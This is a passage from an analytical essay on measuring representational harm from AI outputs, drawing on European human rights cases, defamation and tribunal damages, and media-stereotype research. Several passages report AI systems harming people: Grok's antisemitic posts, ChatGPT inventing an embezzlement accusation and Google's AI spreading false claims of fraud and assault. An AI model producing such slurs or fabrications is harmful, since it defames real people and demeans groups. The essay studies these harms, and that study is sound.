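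In *Pirali v. Greece* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a refugee's complaint about an anti-immigrant letter in a newspaper because the letter concerned all immigrants and not him personally. This was close to the American rule on large groups. The court changed its position in *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), accepting that negative stereotyping of a group, "when it reaches a certain level", can affect its members' self-worth and therefore their private lives.

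Mustafa Aksu, a Roma man from Ankara, had complained about a book and two dictionaries. The book, which Turkey's Ministry of Culture published, said that the Gypsies of central Ankara lived by stealing, begging and robbing jewellery shops, among other things. The dictionaries defined "becoming a Gypsy" as "displaying miserly behaviour". Aksu lost by sixteen votes to one. The majority accepted that the book was a genuine academic study, and that its author made no negative claims about Roma in general and had criticised prejudice against them. They observed that a dictionary "reflects the language used by society", though they would have preferred such expressions to be labelled "pejorative" rather than "metaphorical". The dissenting judge, Alvina Gyulumyan, thought that academic authorship was no excuse for insulting an ethnic group. Timmer (2012), in *Stereotypes of Roma*, regretted that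 the judges had avoided properly analysing discrimination, but considered it crucial that they had recognised stereotyping as a human rights issue at all.

The dictionary defence would not fit an AI developer very well, even though a model also learns from the language that society uses. A lexicographer reports how people use a word and can warn readers that it is an insult, whereas a model that keeps casting Maria as the struggling student is using the stereotype, without any warning. The output of image models is also sometimes more skewed than the society it supposedly reflects.

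The judges in *Aksu* didn't explain what the "certain level" was. The explanation came in the European Court of Human Rights' *Budinova and Chaprazov v. Bulgaria* (2021). Volen Siderov, the leader of the far-right party Ataka, had spent much of 2005 telling television viewers and crowds about "Gypsy terror" and a "genocide" of Bulgarians. Two Roma journalists sued for an apology and an order to stop, and the Bulgarian courts turned them down. The Strasbourg judges found a violation of Articles 8 and 14 and set out the factors that decide whether a statement is severe enough:

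- the group's characteristics, such as its size, how alike its members are, its position in society and any history of stigma
- the content of the statement, especially how far it conveys a stereotype of the whole group, and which stereotype
- the form of the statement
- the context, including the political climate at the time
- the reach, which may depend on where and how the speaker made the statement
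- the author's position and status

They also consider whether the statement affects a core aspect of the group's identity and dignity. No factor automatically takes priority, and a claim can succeed even if one factor is weak. In *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria*, decided on the same day, the European Court of Human Rights considered Siderov's statements about Jews. The worst were in two books that apparently few people had bought, but the judges held that his later political rise, including second place in a presidential election, must have made the statements much more notorious.

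Bulgaria argued that Ataka's loss of votes suggested Siderov hadn't seriously influenced Bulgarian society. The party's share of the vote did fall, from 9.4% in 2009 to 4.5% in 2014, though people change their votes for many reasons. The European Court of Human Rights held that the statements were "capable of" having a sufficient impact on Roma identity and self-worth, and did not require proof that they had done so.

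### The two judgments of May 2026

The judges applied the same factors on 12 May 2026 in two cases about another party leader, Valeri Simeonov. Speaking in the Bulgarian parliament in December 2014, he had called Roma "brazen, arrogant and brutalised humanoids" and compared Roma mothers to "street bitches". He repeated part of this in a second speech in March 2015. Simeonov insisted that he meant only some Roma. A similar qualification had helped the book's author in *Aksu*, but here the judges found that listeners were unlikely to analyse the wording closely and would come away with the hostile impression left by his remarks as a whole.

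Two Roma journalists sued Simeonov and won an order against him at first instance, but lost on appeal. The higher Bulgarian courts held that only "actual and observable consequences" in the journalists' own legal situation could show that the speeches had affected them. In *Budinova and Isaev v. Bulgaria* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights treated this requirement as the central error and found a violation of Articles 8 and 14. Each journalist had asked for €2,500 in damages, but the court awarded none, holding that the finding of a violation was sufficient. It granted only costs of about €4,240.

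In *Asen Asenov v. Bulgaria* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights considered only the first speech. Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission had fined Simeonov 1,000 levs (€511) and told him not to do it again, but the Supreme Administrative Court had quashed the decision. The European Court again found a violation of Articles 8 and 14. Asenov had left the amount of damages to the judges, who awarded him none but granted €2,100 in costs.

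These rulings combine the two views of representational harm. As in the effects view, the judges describe the harm as an effect on people's identity and self-worth. But they infer that effect from the statement and its setting, as someone who holds the standing view would, and don't ask for measurements. They have also held that an applicant's own perceptions aren't decisive. This approach is sensible for a court, because few applicants could prove what one speech did to their self-confidence, but it is little help in estimating the size of the effect.

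The lack of damages isn't a measure of the harm either. In *Behar and Budinova v. Bulgaria*, Ilieva (2021) complained that the 2021 cases, which she had brought as a lawyer, ended without damages. She pointed out that a survivor of the Mauthausen concentration camp had received €5,000 in *Lewit v. Austria* (2019) over an article that defamed the camp's survivors, and asked whether attacks on entire communities are less harmful. A more innocent explanation is that any award would have compensated the applicants for the Bulgarian courts' failure, not for the speeches themselves, and that the applicants hadn't asked those courts for damages.

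Ilieva's other criticism is harder to answer. She fears that milder material will never reach a threshold that the judges developed in cases of extreme vilification. Herring and Robinson (2024), in *A right to live without stigma?*, also find that the required level of seriousness is hard to define and that outcomes depend heavily on the facts of each case. Nearly everything reported in audits of generative models is much milder than Simeonov's speeches.

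### Applying the factors to two kinds of output

One example is GPT Image 2's 64 pictures of people programming alone, which all show men. The group affected is women, who are half the population and extremely varied but have a long history of exclusion from technical work. The content includes no statement about women, and the form is bland illustration. The context matters more, because women are already a minority in the field. The pattern's reach could be very large if millions of people use the same model. The author is a company, which holds no political office but has a great deal of influence over what people see.

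A lawyer for the women could make two further arguments. The first is that the Strasbourg judges might consider the 64 pictures together, because they consider statements as a whole and relied on the overall message of many broadcasts in Siderov's case. The second is that a message can be implicit. Herring and Robinson discuss *Crowter*, a 2022 British case in which people with Down syndrome argued that abortion law implied that disabled lives are worth less. They lost, but the Court of Appeal appeared to accept that an implicit message in the law could violate Article 8 in some circumstances.

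Even so, the pictures would almost certainly not meet the threshold. They don't vilify anyone, and in *Aksu* the court found no violation over a book whose author wrote that certain Roma lived by theft. The pictures could still be harmful, because the threshold determines only when a state owes someone a remedy.

Open racial abuse by a chatbot, such as Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, is quite different, because both the group and the content point towards severity. In *Behar*, the European Court of Human Rights described Jews in Europe as a vulnerable minority and readily recognised familiar antisemitic narratives. Grok's replies were crude and public. Their reach is uncertain, but the books in *Behar* had few readers, which suggests that limited reach wouldn't defeat a claim.

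The author's position is the weakest factor here, because a chatbot isn't a rising politician. But Herring and Robinson also discuss *Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania* (2020), which concerned Facebook comments on a gay couple's photograph, some calling for the couple to be burnt or castrated. Those comments were serious enough for Article 8 to apply, even though they came from private individuals. Grok's posts would therefore have a good chance of reaching that threshold if a court in Europe refused a remedy. In the United States, no individual would have a libel claim over the same posts, because they insulted too many people at once.

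### Where the factors do not fit a model

Intent affects how the Strasbourg judges reason, although it isn't on their list. They described Siderov's and Simeonov's statements as "meant to vilify", and they excused the author in *Aksu* partly because they saw no evidence that he was insincere. Comparable intent is hard to find behind a skewed set of pictures. Strasbourg Observers (2010), a law blog, argued after an earlier ruling in the *Aksu* case that intent shouldn't matter, because people often stereotype unconsciously and discrimination can be a matter of effects alone. That approach would allow claims about models, but claimants would again need evidence of effects. The developer's knowledge might be a more practical substitute for intent, since a company that has read the audits and changes nothing is in a different position from one that had no way of knowing.

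A larger difficulty is that a chatbot usually answers one person in private, whereas a politician addresses the public. Waldron's assurance depends on what people can see around them, and only the user sees a slur in a private chat. Private insults can still be serious. In *F.O. v. Croatia*, which Herring and Robinson also discuss, a teacher called a pupil a moron and an idiot, and the judges found that this engaged the boy's rights under Article 8. They stressed that he was a minor and that the teacher had authority over him, but also that his classmates had heard the insults.

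A chatbot that abuses its own user might fit that precedent. The factors work much less well when a chatbot tells someone who isn't Roma that Roma are thieves. No Roma person is present to feel insulted or likely to find out, so there is nobody to bring a claim, even though a million such conversations could change as many minds as a broadcast.

Authorship is also unclear. The developer trains the model, another company may write its instructions, a user supplies the prompt and someone else may publish the result. If a user works hard to extract a slur, we would naturally treat the user as the author. If a lecturer asks for pictures of a programmer and gets a man every time, the skew comes from the model, but the lecturer chooses to show the picture to students.

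The European Court of Human Rights considers an author's status because the words of prominent politicians are more likely to influence people, as it explained in *Budinova and Isaev*. For a model, the closest equivalent is how much its users trust it, which varies by product and user.

Uncertainty about the author also affects the free speech argument. Beauharnais and Simeonov both had opinions they wanted to express. If nobody meant to say anything with 64 pictures of male programmers, it is hard to see whose opinion the law would suppress by requiring a more varied set. That would weaken Black's objection considerably. But a developer could reply that deciding what its model draws is an editorial choice, and that a state that dictates it is doing what Black feared.

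## How courts put a sum on injured dignity

The Roma journalists who won their cases in Strasbourg received costs and a finding in their favour, but no compensation for the injury itself. Judges and juries elsewhere regularly award money for injured dignity, usually to one person who has been defamed, exposed or harassed. These awards are an obvious place to look for a value for w, the weight in the formula for total harm that converts an injury into a unit that can also measure other harms.

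### Damages without proof of loss

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Lawyers use the term "dignitary torts" for a loose group of torts that injure someone's standing or peace of mind rather than their body or property. Defamation covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. The privacy torts cover acts such as spying on someone or publishing intimate facts about them, even if the facts are true. Intentional infliction of emotional distress covers outrageous conduct that causes severe distress, even if nobody else hears about it.

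A plaintiff can win any of these cases without having lost money, but what she has to prove instead depends on the tort. In a claim for inflicted distress, she needs evidence of the distress, because that is the injury. In defamation, American courts have traditionally presumed harm from certain kinds of statement. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, lists these as false claims that someone committed a crime, has a "loathsome disease", is unfit for their profession (calling a doctor a quack is a standard example) or is guilty of serious sexual misconduct. Many courts also presume harm from anything defamatory in writing. Otherwise the plaintiff has to show "special harm", meaning the loss of something of economic value, such as a job.

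The presumption has a practical purpose, because friends who stop calling and employers who never reply don't usually explain why, and requiring strict proof would defeat the claims of many people with real losses. The legal scholar Robert Post gave a deeper reason in 1986, in what the note calls the most compelling account of what defamation law protects. He argued that reputation is partly the dignity that comes with full membership in society. In his view, a defamer invites others to treat someone as less than a full member, and a verdict against the defamer confirms that person's membership.

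If the practical reason for presumed damages is right, they are a guess at effects that nobody could observe. On Post's account, they compensate for an injury to standing, whatever the audience did afterward. A jury doesn't have to say which harm it is compensating, so a presumed award is poor evidence of the size of either.

The U.S. Supreme Court restricted damages awarded without evidence of loss in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, had represented the family of a young man shot dead by a policeman. The magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called Gertz a "Leninist" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, described defamation law as an oddity because juries could award compensation without evidence of loss, and he worried that they would use this freedom to punish unpopular opinions. The justices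 decided that a private person who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury. To get presumed or punitive damages, the plaintiff has to prove "actual malice", which means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. In 1985 the justices confined this limit to statements on matters of public concern.

In *Gertz*, Powell counted humiliation, mental anguish and damage to a person's standing in the community as actual injury, not just financial loss, as long as there was evidence of them. The case also shows that the total award can be a misleading measure of injury. A first jury gave Gertz $50,000. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, a second jury gave him $400,000, but $300,000 of that was punitive damages, which reflected the publisher's conduct more than Gertz's injury.

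### The Vento bands

British employment tribunals have a much more orderly system. When an employer discriminates against a worker, the tribunal can compensate her for injury to feelings, choosing the amount from one of three bands. The Vento bands are named after Angela Vento, a probationary police officer in West Yorkshire who suffered sex discrimination and lost her job. A tribunal had awarded her £50,000 for injured feelings alone. In 2002 the Court of Appeal set the award at £18,000 and created the bands to make later awards more consistent.

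| Band | Typical case | Range in 2002 | Range for claims from 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less serious, such as a one-off incident | £500 to £5,000 | £1,300 to £12,600 |
| Middle | Serious, but not enough for the upper band | £5,000 to £15,000 | £12,600 to £37,700 |
| Upper | The most serious, such as a long campaign of harassment | £15,000 to £25,000 | £37,700 to £62,900 |

The Employment Tribunals' *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury* (2026) gives the current figures and states that awards can exceed £62,900 in the most exceptional cases. The figures are about two and a half times those from 2002 because of inflation and a general 10% uplift in damages, not because judges now take discrimination more seriously.

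Tribunals compensate financial loss separately. Vento received about £166,000 for lost future earnings, roughly nine times the award for her feelings. This division matches the one between allocative and dignitary harm. Anyone can check the earnings award against a police pay scale, but the award for feelings follows a convention that judges try to apply evenly.

The bands combine the effects view with a little of the standing view. Within a band, the tribunal is supposed to consider how the treatment affected this particular claimant, so two people who hear the same remark may receive different amounts. But the Court of Appeal said that tribunals should avoid awards below £500, because a smaller sum might not seem a proper recognition of the injury. The minimum is therefore partly a way of showing respect, and an award of £1,300 in the mildest proven case doesn't necessarily measure the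 distress it caused.

These awards come closer than most to putting a sum on a demeaning portrayal, because British harassment law covers remarks that nobody aimed at the claimant. For example, a woman who keeps overhearing her colleagues belittle women can claim if the remarks created a degrading environment for her and it is reasonable to see them as having that effect. But each award still compensates one person for harassment at work, and that person can tell a tribunal what she heard and how it affected her.

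### False AI statements about named people

People have also begun to sue over false statements that AI systems generate about them. These cases are easier than cases about stereotypes because they concern invented facts about individuals, but they show what a court wants to know before it awards damages for a model's output.

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun rights commentator, brought the first known AI defamation case to reach a decision. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary that accused Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown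 that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

Walters argued that the court should presume harm because the output accused him of embezzlement, which is a crime. But according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he had already admitted under questioning that the output hadn't damaged him. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, adds that under *Gertz*, presumed damages would have required actual malice. Walters also couldn't get punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

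Only one man read the output in *Walters*, and he concluded that it was false. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a much better case on this point. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after Google searches showed the company settling a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. A court may not accept that figure, but each cancelled contract has a price and a date, and the customers can testify about why they cancelled.

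Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, claims a far larger audience. He sued Google over 22 statements from its AI tools, including false reports that he had been accused of raping a minor and had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this early stage she had to accept his allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling does not establish what Google did.

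One of those allegations is that Google's AI gave false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 different users, a number that came from the AI itself. Google pointed out that Starbuck was relying on its product for this number while accusing it of constant fabrication. Adams let the allegation stand because it was at least possible. The number is probably another fabrication, since a chatbot doesn't normally have access to a count of what it has told other people. But Google may have records that would give a better number, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that an outside auditor would never see. Without such records, V, the number of viewings, is very hard to establish.

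Starbuck also described two people who approached him in 2025. One asked whether the reported assault allegations were real, and the other seemed to believe that he had joined the Capitol riot. Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed the statement, although belief would affect the size of the harm. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply instead, because courts there don't presume damages. Adams found that the choice made no difference for now, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described specific fears of an attack on his family.

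Two publishers in Germany have had more success. A Munich court held Google directly liable for AI summaries that linked them to fraud and subscription traps, in a judgment that *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* (PPC Land, 2026) dates to 28 May. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per breach. The fines are meant to enforce the order, not to estimate the harm. Google said it would appeal.

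The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth American AI libel claims in June, both from a man who says Google's and xAI's systems misreported a settled regulatory case as a court finding of fraud. No plaintiff had won any of the main earlier suits by late 2025, according to The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix*, and Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) reported that most such cases had been dismissed or quietly settled. The 2026 rulings in Delaware and Munich favored the plaintiffs, but neither put a figure on the harm.

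These cases don't yet put a sum on the harm, but they do show that the number of readers is a poor measure of it by itself. A few customers who believe a lie can cost a company more than a million users who dismiss it. English law similarly requires a claimant to show serious harm to reputation. Tedone doubts that a claim like Walters's would meet this threshold, and adds that outputs vary so much between users that the audience may be hard to establish. She also suggests that warnings about errors may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. In that case, the average effect of a false output would grow even if models made no more mistakes.

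Usually nobody can sue over a stereotype. The Maria who keeps struggling at school in generated stories isn't a real person, and no customer can testify about what she lost. Edwards and Binns consider libel law less than ideal even for real people in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), partly because it focuses on damages and does little to prevent further libel. That criticism applies more strongly to a skew across millions of outputs.

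### Losses that depend on the audience's prejudice

Suppose a former classmate makes a fake pornographic image of a young woman, and an employer withdraws a job offer after seeing it. A court can put a value on the lost job. But she lost it because the employer thinks less of women who pose for such pictures, and a judge may believe that nobody should think less of them. The note in the *Michigan Law Review* uses a similar case to discuss whether defamation law should count the loss.

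Under what the note calls the realist approach, a court asks only whether people would in fact think less of the plaintiff. American judges once applied this approach to race. In 1888 the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld a judgment for a white man whom the defendant had called black, saying it was "concerned with these social conditions simply as facts". South Carolina's highest court ruled much the same way in 1957, while insisting that the description implied no fault of any kind.

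Under the normative approach, a court asks whether people would be justified in thinking less of the plaintiff, and rejects the claim if they wouldn't be. Judges take this approach to avoid giving official approval to a prejudice. The fitness instructor Richard Simmons, for example, sued over a false story that he had changed sex. In 2017 a Los Angeles judge acknowledged widespread hostility to transgender people, but declined to treat the story as automatically defamatory because that would validate the hostility. The note objects that this approach can leave a badly injured person with nothing and reward a defamer for exploiting an ugly enough prejudice. The man who made the fake image could argue in his defense that it is outdated to think less of someone for being nude.

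In *Albright v. Morton* (2004), a federal judge in Massachusetts reached a workable compromise by refusing to presume that calling a man gay damages him, but leaving room for a plaintiff with evidence of a specific loss. An estimate of harm can count losses caused by prejudice more freely than a court can, because it doesn't give the prejudice official approval. Much representational harm works through other people's prejudices, so leaving out all such losses would leave little to count. Including them makes the estimate depend on the audience as well as the model. In *Stern v. Cosby* (2009), a federal court in New York cited opinion polls on gay marriage when it decided that a false claim of homosexuality was no longer damaging enough to justify presuming harm. The harm from an unchanged AI output can likewise shrink if attitudes improve.

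The Louisiana case also shows that a court may count only part of the harm. The white man's loss was real, because people treated as black in Louisiana lost things that everyone was owed. His loss would count as a harm under Chien and Danks's baseline of what people are justly entitled to. So would the far larger losses of the state's black residents, who lived with the same treatment every day and received nothing from the judgment.

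### Multiplying an award by a group

It is tempting to take the smallest award in the Vento bands and multiply it by the size of a group. Take a single picture of a male programmer, and suppose that it injures the dignity of every woman and girl in the United Kingdom, about 35 million people:

£1,300 × 35,000,000 = £45.5 billion

GPT Image 2 drew 64 such men in the audit by Entezami and colleagues. At £45.5 billion each, those pictures would total £2.9 trillion, roughly what the British economy produced in 2024.

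The largest error is assuming that all 35 million people know about the picture. Almost none of them will ever see it, and a claimant can't have hurt feelings about a remark she never learns of. Knowing that an image exists can be enough to cause hurt. The *Michigan Law Review* note describes schoolgirls who suffered from knowing that there were fake nude images of them, though they had never seen the images. But a bland picture of a programmer doesn't attract that kind of attention. It may still change other people's beliefs without the claimant's knowledge, and she may lose opportunities as a result. An award for injured feelings doesn't cover that loss, so the total omits it, even though the total is far too high.

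The multiplication also doesn't account for whether a remark is aimed at someone. A worker whose manager tells her that women can't program has good reason to think he means her. The picture doesn't refer to anyone in particular, so a woman who sees it can easily decide that it has nothing to do with her. Harassment law does allow claims over remarks aimed at somebody else, but only if they affect the claimant's own surroundings, which a picture on a stranger's screen doesn't do.

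The relationship between the parties also matters. An employer controls a worker's pay and prospects, and she has to keep seeing the same people at work. Part of the injury comes from that dependence. Most people can close an image generator and forget about it. A student whose lecturer shows one of its images is between these two cases, because the lecturer has some authority over her and she can't easily leave the course.

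A tribunal bases its award on the whole course of treatment rather than adding £1,300 for every insult. A long campaign can move the case into a higher band, but the top of the upper band is £62,900, only about 48 times the bottom of the lower one. Even a worker who had endured hundreds of incidents would normally receive no more than that. Awarding a separate sum for each of 64 similar pictures would depart from this practice, even for a woman who had seen them all.

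In an invented example, a million people see the picture, half of them are women, and one woman in a hundred notices the pattern and minds it. Correcting for awareness alone then leaves 5,000 people and a total of £6.5 million, 7,000 times less than before. Even this is probably too high, because it still treats each woman like a worker who has proved discrimination by her employer. The total also depends almost entirely on the assumed one in a hundred, which no tribunal can supply.

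The UK Supreme Court faced a real version of this calculation in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked their browsing. He suggested £750 for each user, or about £3 billion in total, without evidence of what had happened to any individual. The judges rejected the claim because the law required proof of damage or distress, which would differ from one person to the next, but they did not find that the tracking was harmless. Similarly, an absurd total for the pictures is a reason to distrust the multiplication, but it doesn't settle how much harm they do.

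A tariff can supply a rank order and a rough ceiling per person. The order holds only within that tariff, since different bodies set their scales for different purposes. In 2020, for instance, the British government set the sum for bereavement in England and Wales at £15,120, far below the upper Vento band, though few people would consider losing a spouse milder than harassment at work. Converting the bands into wellbeing-years would therefore require separate evidence about how people feel.

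Within those limits, the tariff's ceiling helps rule out estimates that are too high. An estimate implying that skewed pictures did the average woman more than £62,900 worth of injury to her feelings would almost certainly be wrong, because it would rank them above a long campaign of harassment by her employer. The tariff is less useful for small injuries. One lecture slide surely belongs below a manager's one-off insult, and so below £1,300, but the bands go no lower, so we can't use them to tell whether the figure should be £100 or a fraction of a penny.

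## What decades of research on media stereotypes have measured

For about fifty years, communication researchers and psychologists have studied how often ordinary portrayals harm people, mostly in television, advertising and news. Tribunals can put a sum on a proven injury, but they don't measure how often such injuries occur. In the formula for total harm, the research is relevant to e (the average effect of viewing one harmful output) and t (how long that effect lasts). As in research on AI, far more people have measured how television portrays women, Latinos or the elderly than have tested whether those portrayals change viewers.

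Most of the results are either a d, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, or an r, which is a correlation and runs from −1 to 1. When the two groups are equal in size, a d of 0.2 is about the same as an r of 0.1.

### Cultivation

The American communication scholar George Gerbner began cultivation research in the 1970s. He was more interested in the effects of repetition than in whether a violent scene made a child more aggressive shortly afterwards, which other researchers were testing. He thought that television told nearly everyone the same kinds of story, for hours a day and for years, and that heavy viewers would gradually come to believe that the real world resembled television. In his project, researchers counted what programmes showed, much as auditors now count what models generate in images, and surveyed viewers about their beliefs.

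Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, carefully worded the central prediction as one about viewers who *say* they watch a lot of television. People are poor at estimating their own viewing, which adds noise to the results and probably makes the correlation look smaller than it is. Other errors make it look larger. Someone who is ill or lives on a dangerous street may watch more television because she stays at home, and may also have good reasons unrelated to television to think the world is violent. A survey can adjust for some of these differences but never for all of them.

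The largest summary, *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021), combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples, collected over five decades, and found an overall correlation of 0.107. The correlation hardly changed over that period, although television changed enormously. It was stronger for total viewing than for viewing of particular genres, as Gerbner's theory predicts. Smaller samples gave larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias, because small studies that find nothing are easily left unpublished. The true average may therefore be a little below 0.107.

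That figure covers all kinds of belief, including beliefs about crime unrelated to any social group. *Television Programming and Sex Stereotyping* (Herrett-Skjellum and Allen, 1996), an older summary of research on stereotypes in particular, found that exposure to television increased acceptance of sex stereotypes in both experiments and surveys.

A correlation of 0.107 is easier to judge as a number of people. Suppose half of all viewers hold some stereotyped belief, and we split viewers into a heavy-viewing half and a light-viewing half. About 55 of every 100 heavy viewers would hold the belief, compared with 45 of every 100 light viewers. The gap is narrower for rarer beliefs. If 10 in 100 light viewers held a belief, an effect of the same size would mean about 14 in 100 heavy viewers did. Neither gap would be visible in a circle of friends, but in a country of 50 million adults, 25 million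 would be heavy viewers, and even the smaller gap would mean about a million more of them held the belief.

However, the exposure behind that gap is huge. Someone who watches four more hours a day than a neighbour has watched 14,600 more hours after ten years. If all of that extra viewing moves a belief by a fifth of a standard deviation, the average hour has almost no effect. A teacher who generates a few pictures a week for her slides exposes her class to far less.

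*Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* (2026) is a newer meta-analysis of 155 articles published between 2010 and 2022, with about 350,000 respondents. It reports no significant relationship between how much media people consumed and their attitudes to minorities. The tone of the coverage had a weak effect, which was larger for negative coverage than for positive coverage. These results suggest that 0.107 may be too high a figure for prejudice, though they don't directly contradict Hermann and colleagues, who pooled many other kinds of belief.

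Average effects can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Media Coverage of Immigration and the Polarization of Attitudes* (Schneider-Strawczynski and Valette, 2025) followed the same French people from 2013 to 2017 and compared each person's attitudes when their preferred channel covered immigration more and when it covered it less. This removes the problem that different kinds of people choose different channels. More coverage polarised attitudes, which the researchers attribute to immigration becoming more prominent in viewers' minds and bringing out views they already held. If some people become more hostile and others more sympathetic, a study that reports only the average could find no effect and miss a harm to the people who meet the hostile ones.

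### Priming

Cultivation is slow, whereas priming takes seconds. A portrayal brings certain ideas to mind, and for a while those ideas are easier to recall and influence the viewer's next judgments. In a typical experiment, half of the participants see a news item with a Black suspect and the other half see a neutral item, and then everyone rates how guilty an unrelated defendant seems. Because participants are assigned at random, a difference between the groups can't come from the kind of people who watch crime news.

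Across 49 studies of negative media stereotypes of Black people, with about 10,000 participants, the pooled correlation with viewers' attitudes is 0.22, or 61 people in 100 against 39 in the terms used above. The correlation holds in published and unpublished studies alike, so publication bias probably doesn't explain it. The studies include surveys as well as experiments, so the figure isn't a pure measure of priming. In *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice*, which covers 79 cases with 21,857 participants, negative encounters with a group through the media increased prejudice, with a higher correlation of 0.31. These effects were stronger in experiments than in surveys.

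People in an experiment have to pay attention to material that the researcher chose for its strength, and they answer questions about it minutes later, so their answers are not evidence that a single clip does more lasting damage than years of television. If every stereotyped clip had a permanent effect of the size measured in experiments, heavy viewers would differ from light viewers far more than they do. Either most of the effect fades quickly, or people watching at home barely experience it. A large e from a laboratory should therefore go into the formula with a small t, perhaps minutes or hours.

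The same meta-analysis also found that how long participants spent with the material made no significant difference to its effect on their prejudice. If that holds outside the laboratory, a second picture of a male programmer adds less than the first, and multiplying the effect of one picture by the number of viewings would overestimate the total.

### Threat to the people portrayed

A portrayal can also affect members of the group it depicts. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the term "stereotype threat" in 1995 for the risk of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group. A woman who cares about physics and knows that some people think women are bad at it may worry during a test that a poor result will prove them right. The worry causes stress and takes up working memory that she needs for the problems. This can happen even if she doesn't believe the stereotype. Because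 the experience is unpleasant, she may also lose interest in physics and avoid it. Psychologists use the broader term "social identity threat" for any concern that people will devalue or mistreat someone because of their group.

A separate meta-analysis of the media version of the theory, *Do mass mediated stereotypes harm members of negatively stereotyped groups?* (Appel and Weber, 2017), pooled 33 experiments with 1,831 participants. In some of the best-known experiments, women watched television commercials, which for one group included some that stereotyped women. The women in that group then did worse on a maths test than the others, chose verbal tasks over mathematical ones, and showed less interest in leading a group.

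The pooled effect was d = −0.38, which means the average person who had seen the stereotype would score below about 65% of the control group. The effect was larger on interest in the stereotyped field (−0.53, from 14 experiments) than on test performance (−0.26, from 19). People outside the stereotyped group did slightly better after seeing it (0.17), but this could easily be chance. This difference between the groups is the main reason to think that stereotype threat is different from priming, because a prime should affect everyone who sees it.

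But the effects were much larger in the smaller experiments. Seven of the 33 experiments had fewer than 35 participants from the stereotyped group, and their effects all fell between −0.71 and −0.91. Five had more than 100, and their average effect, weighted by sample size, was about −0.12. In one of these five, 204 Latino school students watched clips from popular television programmes, and the effect was −0.02.

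Appel and Weber saw this problem. A standard statistical test confirmed the pattern, and a correction that fills in the studies presumably missing from the record gave an interval of −0.36 to −0.19. They also calculated that it would take 503 unpublished null results to make the average effect statistically insignificant, and concluded that publication bias was unlikely to explain all of it. That may be right, but a statistically significant effect can still be small. The larger experiments are a better guide to the size of the harm, and they suggest an effect of a third of the headline figure or less.

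### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Since then, several teams have tested stereotype threat with large samples and preregistered plans, so that null results would be reported. Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, published in *Registered Replication Report*. They repeated a 2005 experiment in which women did worse on a maths test when told it measured gender differences. The original experiment tested 45 women and found an effect of −0.82. Eight replications with 822 women found an effect of −0.006, with a margin of about 0.15 either way. The women still scored lower than the men, by 0.37, but the threatening instructions didn't explain that gap.

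Other replications have gone the same way:

- *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* covers 2,064 Dutch high school students. The researchers found no effect among the girls, including those who were anxious about maths or identified strongly with it, who should have been the most vulnerable.
- Inglis and O'Hagan (2022) tested a proposal to ask students about their gender after a test instead of before it. Supporters had estimated that this change could earn nearly 5,000 more American women a year credit in calculus. In a British maths competition, it made no detectable difference to the supposed threat.
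- *Does stereotype threat contribute to the political knowledge gender gap?* reports two rounds, with 671 and 831 participants. Men again knew more about politics than women, but activating the stereotype had no effect.

These teams mostly changed the instructions or questions around a test and didn't show anyone a sexist commercial, so their results don't directly refute the media experiments. They do make the findings of those experiments harder to believe. Appel and Weber point out that the threat in the classic experiments was part of the test itself, whereas a viewer can mentally set aside an advertisement unrelated to her task. If a stereotype doesn't affect performance when the person giving the test invokes it, it is unlikely to have a large effect when an advertisement does.

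The psychologist Mary Murphy, a former student of Steele's, defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that threat is an experience and that poor performance is only one possible result. On this view, a woman may feel the threat strongly and still do well, especially if the test is easy and she is determined to prove people wrong. Murphy adds that stereotypes about women and maths have weakened since the 1990s, so the old manipulations may no longer work, and that the effects of racial stereotypes seem to persist.

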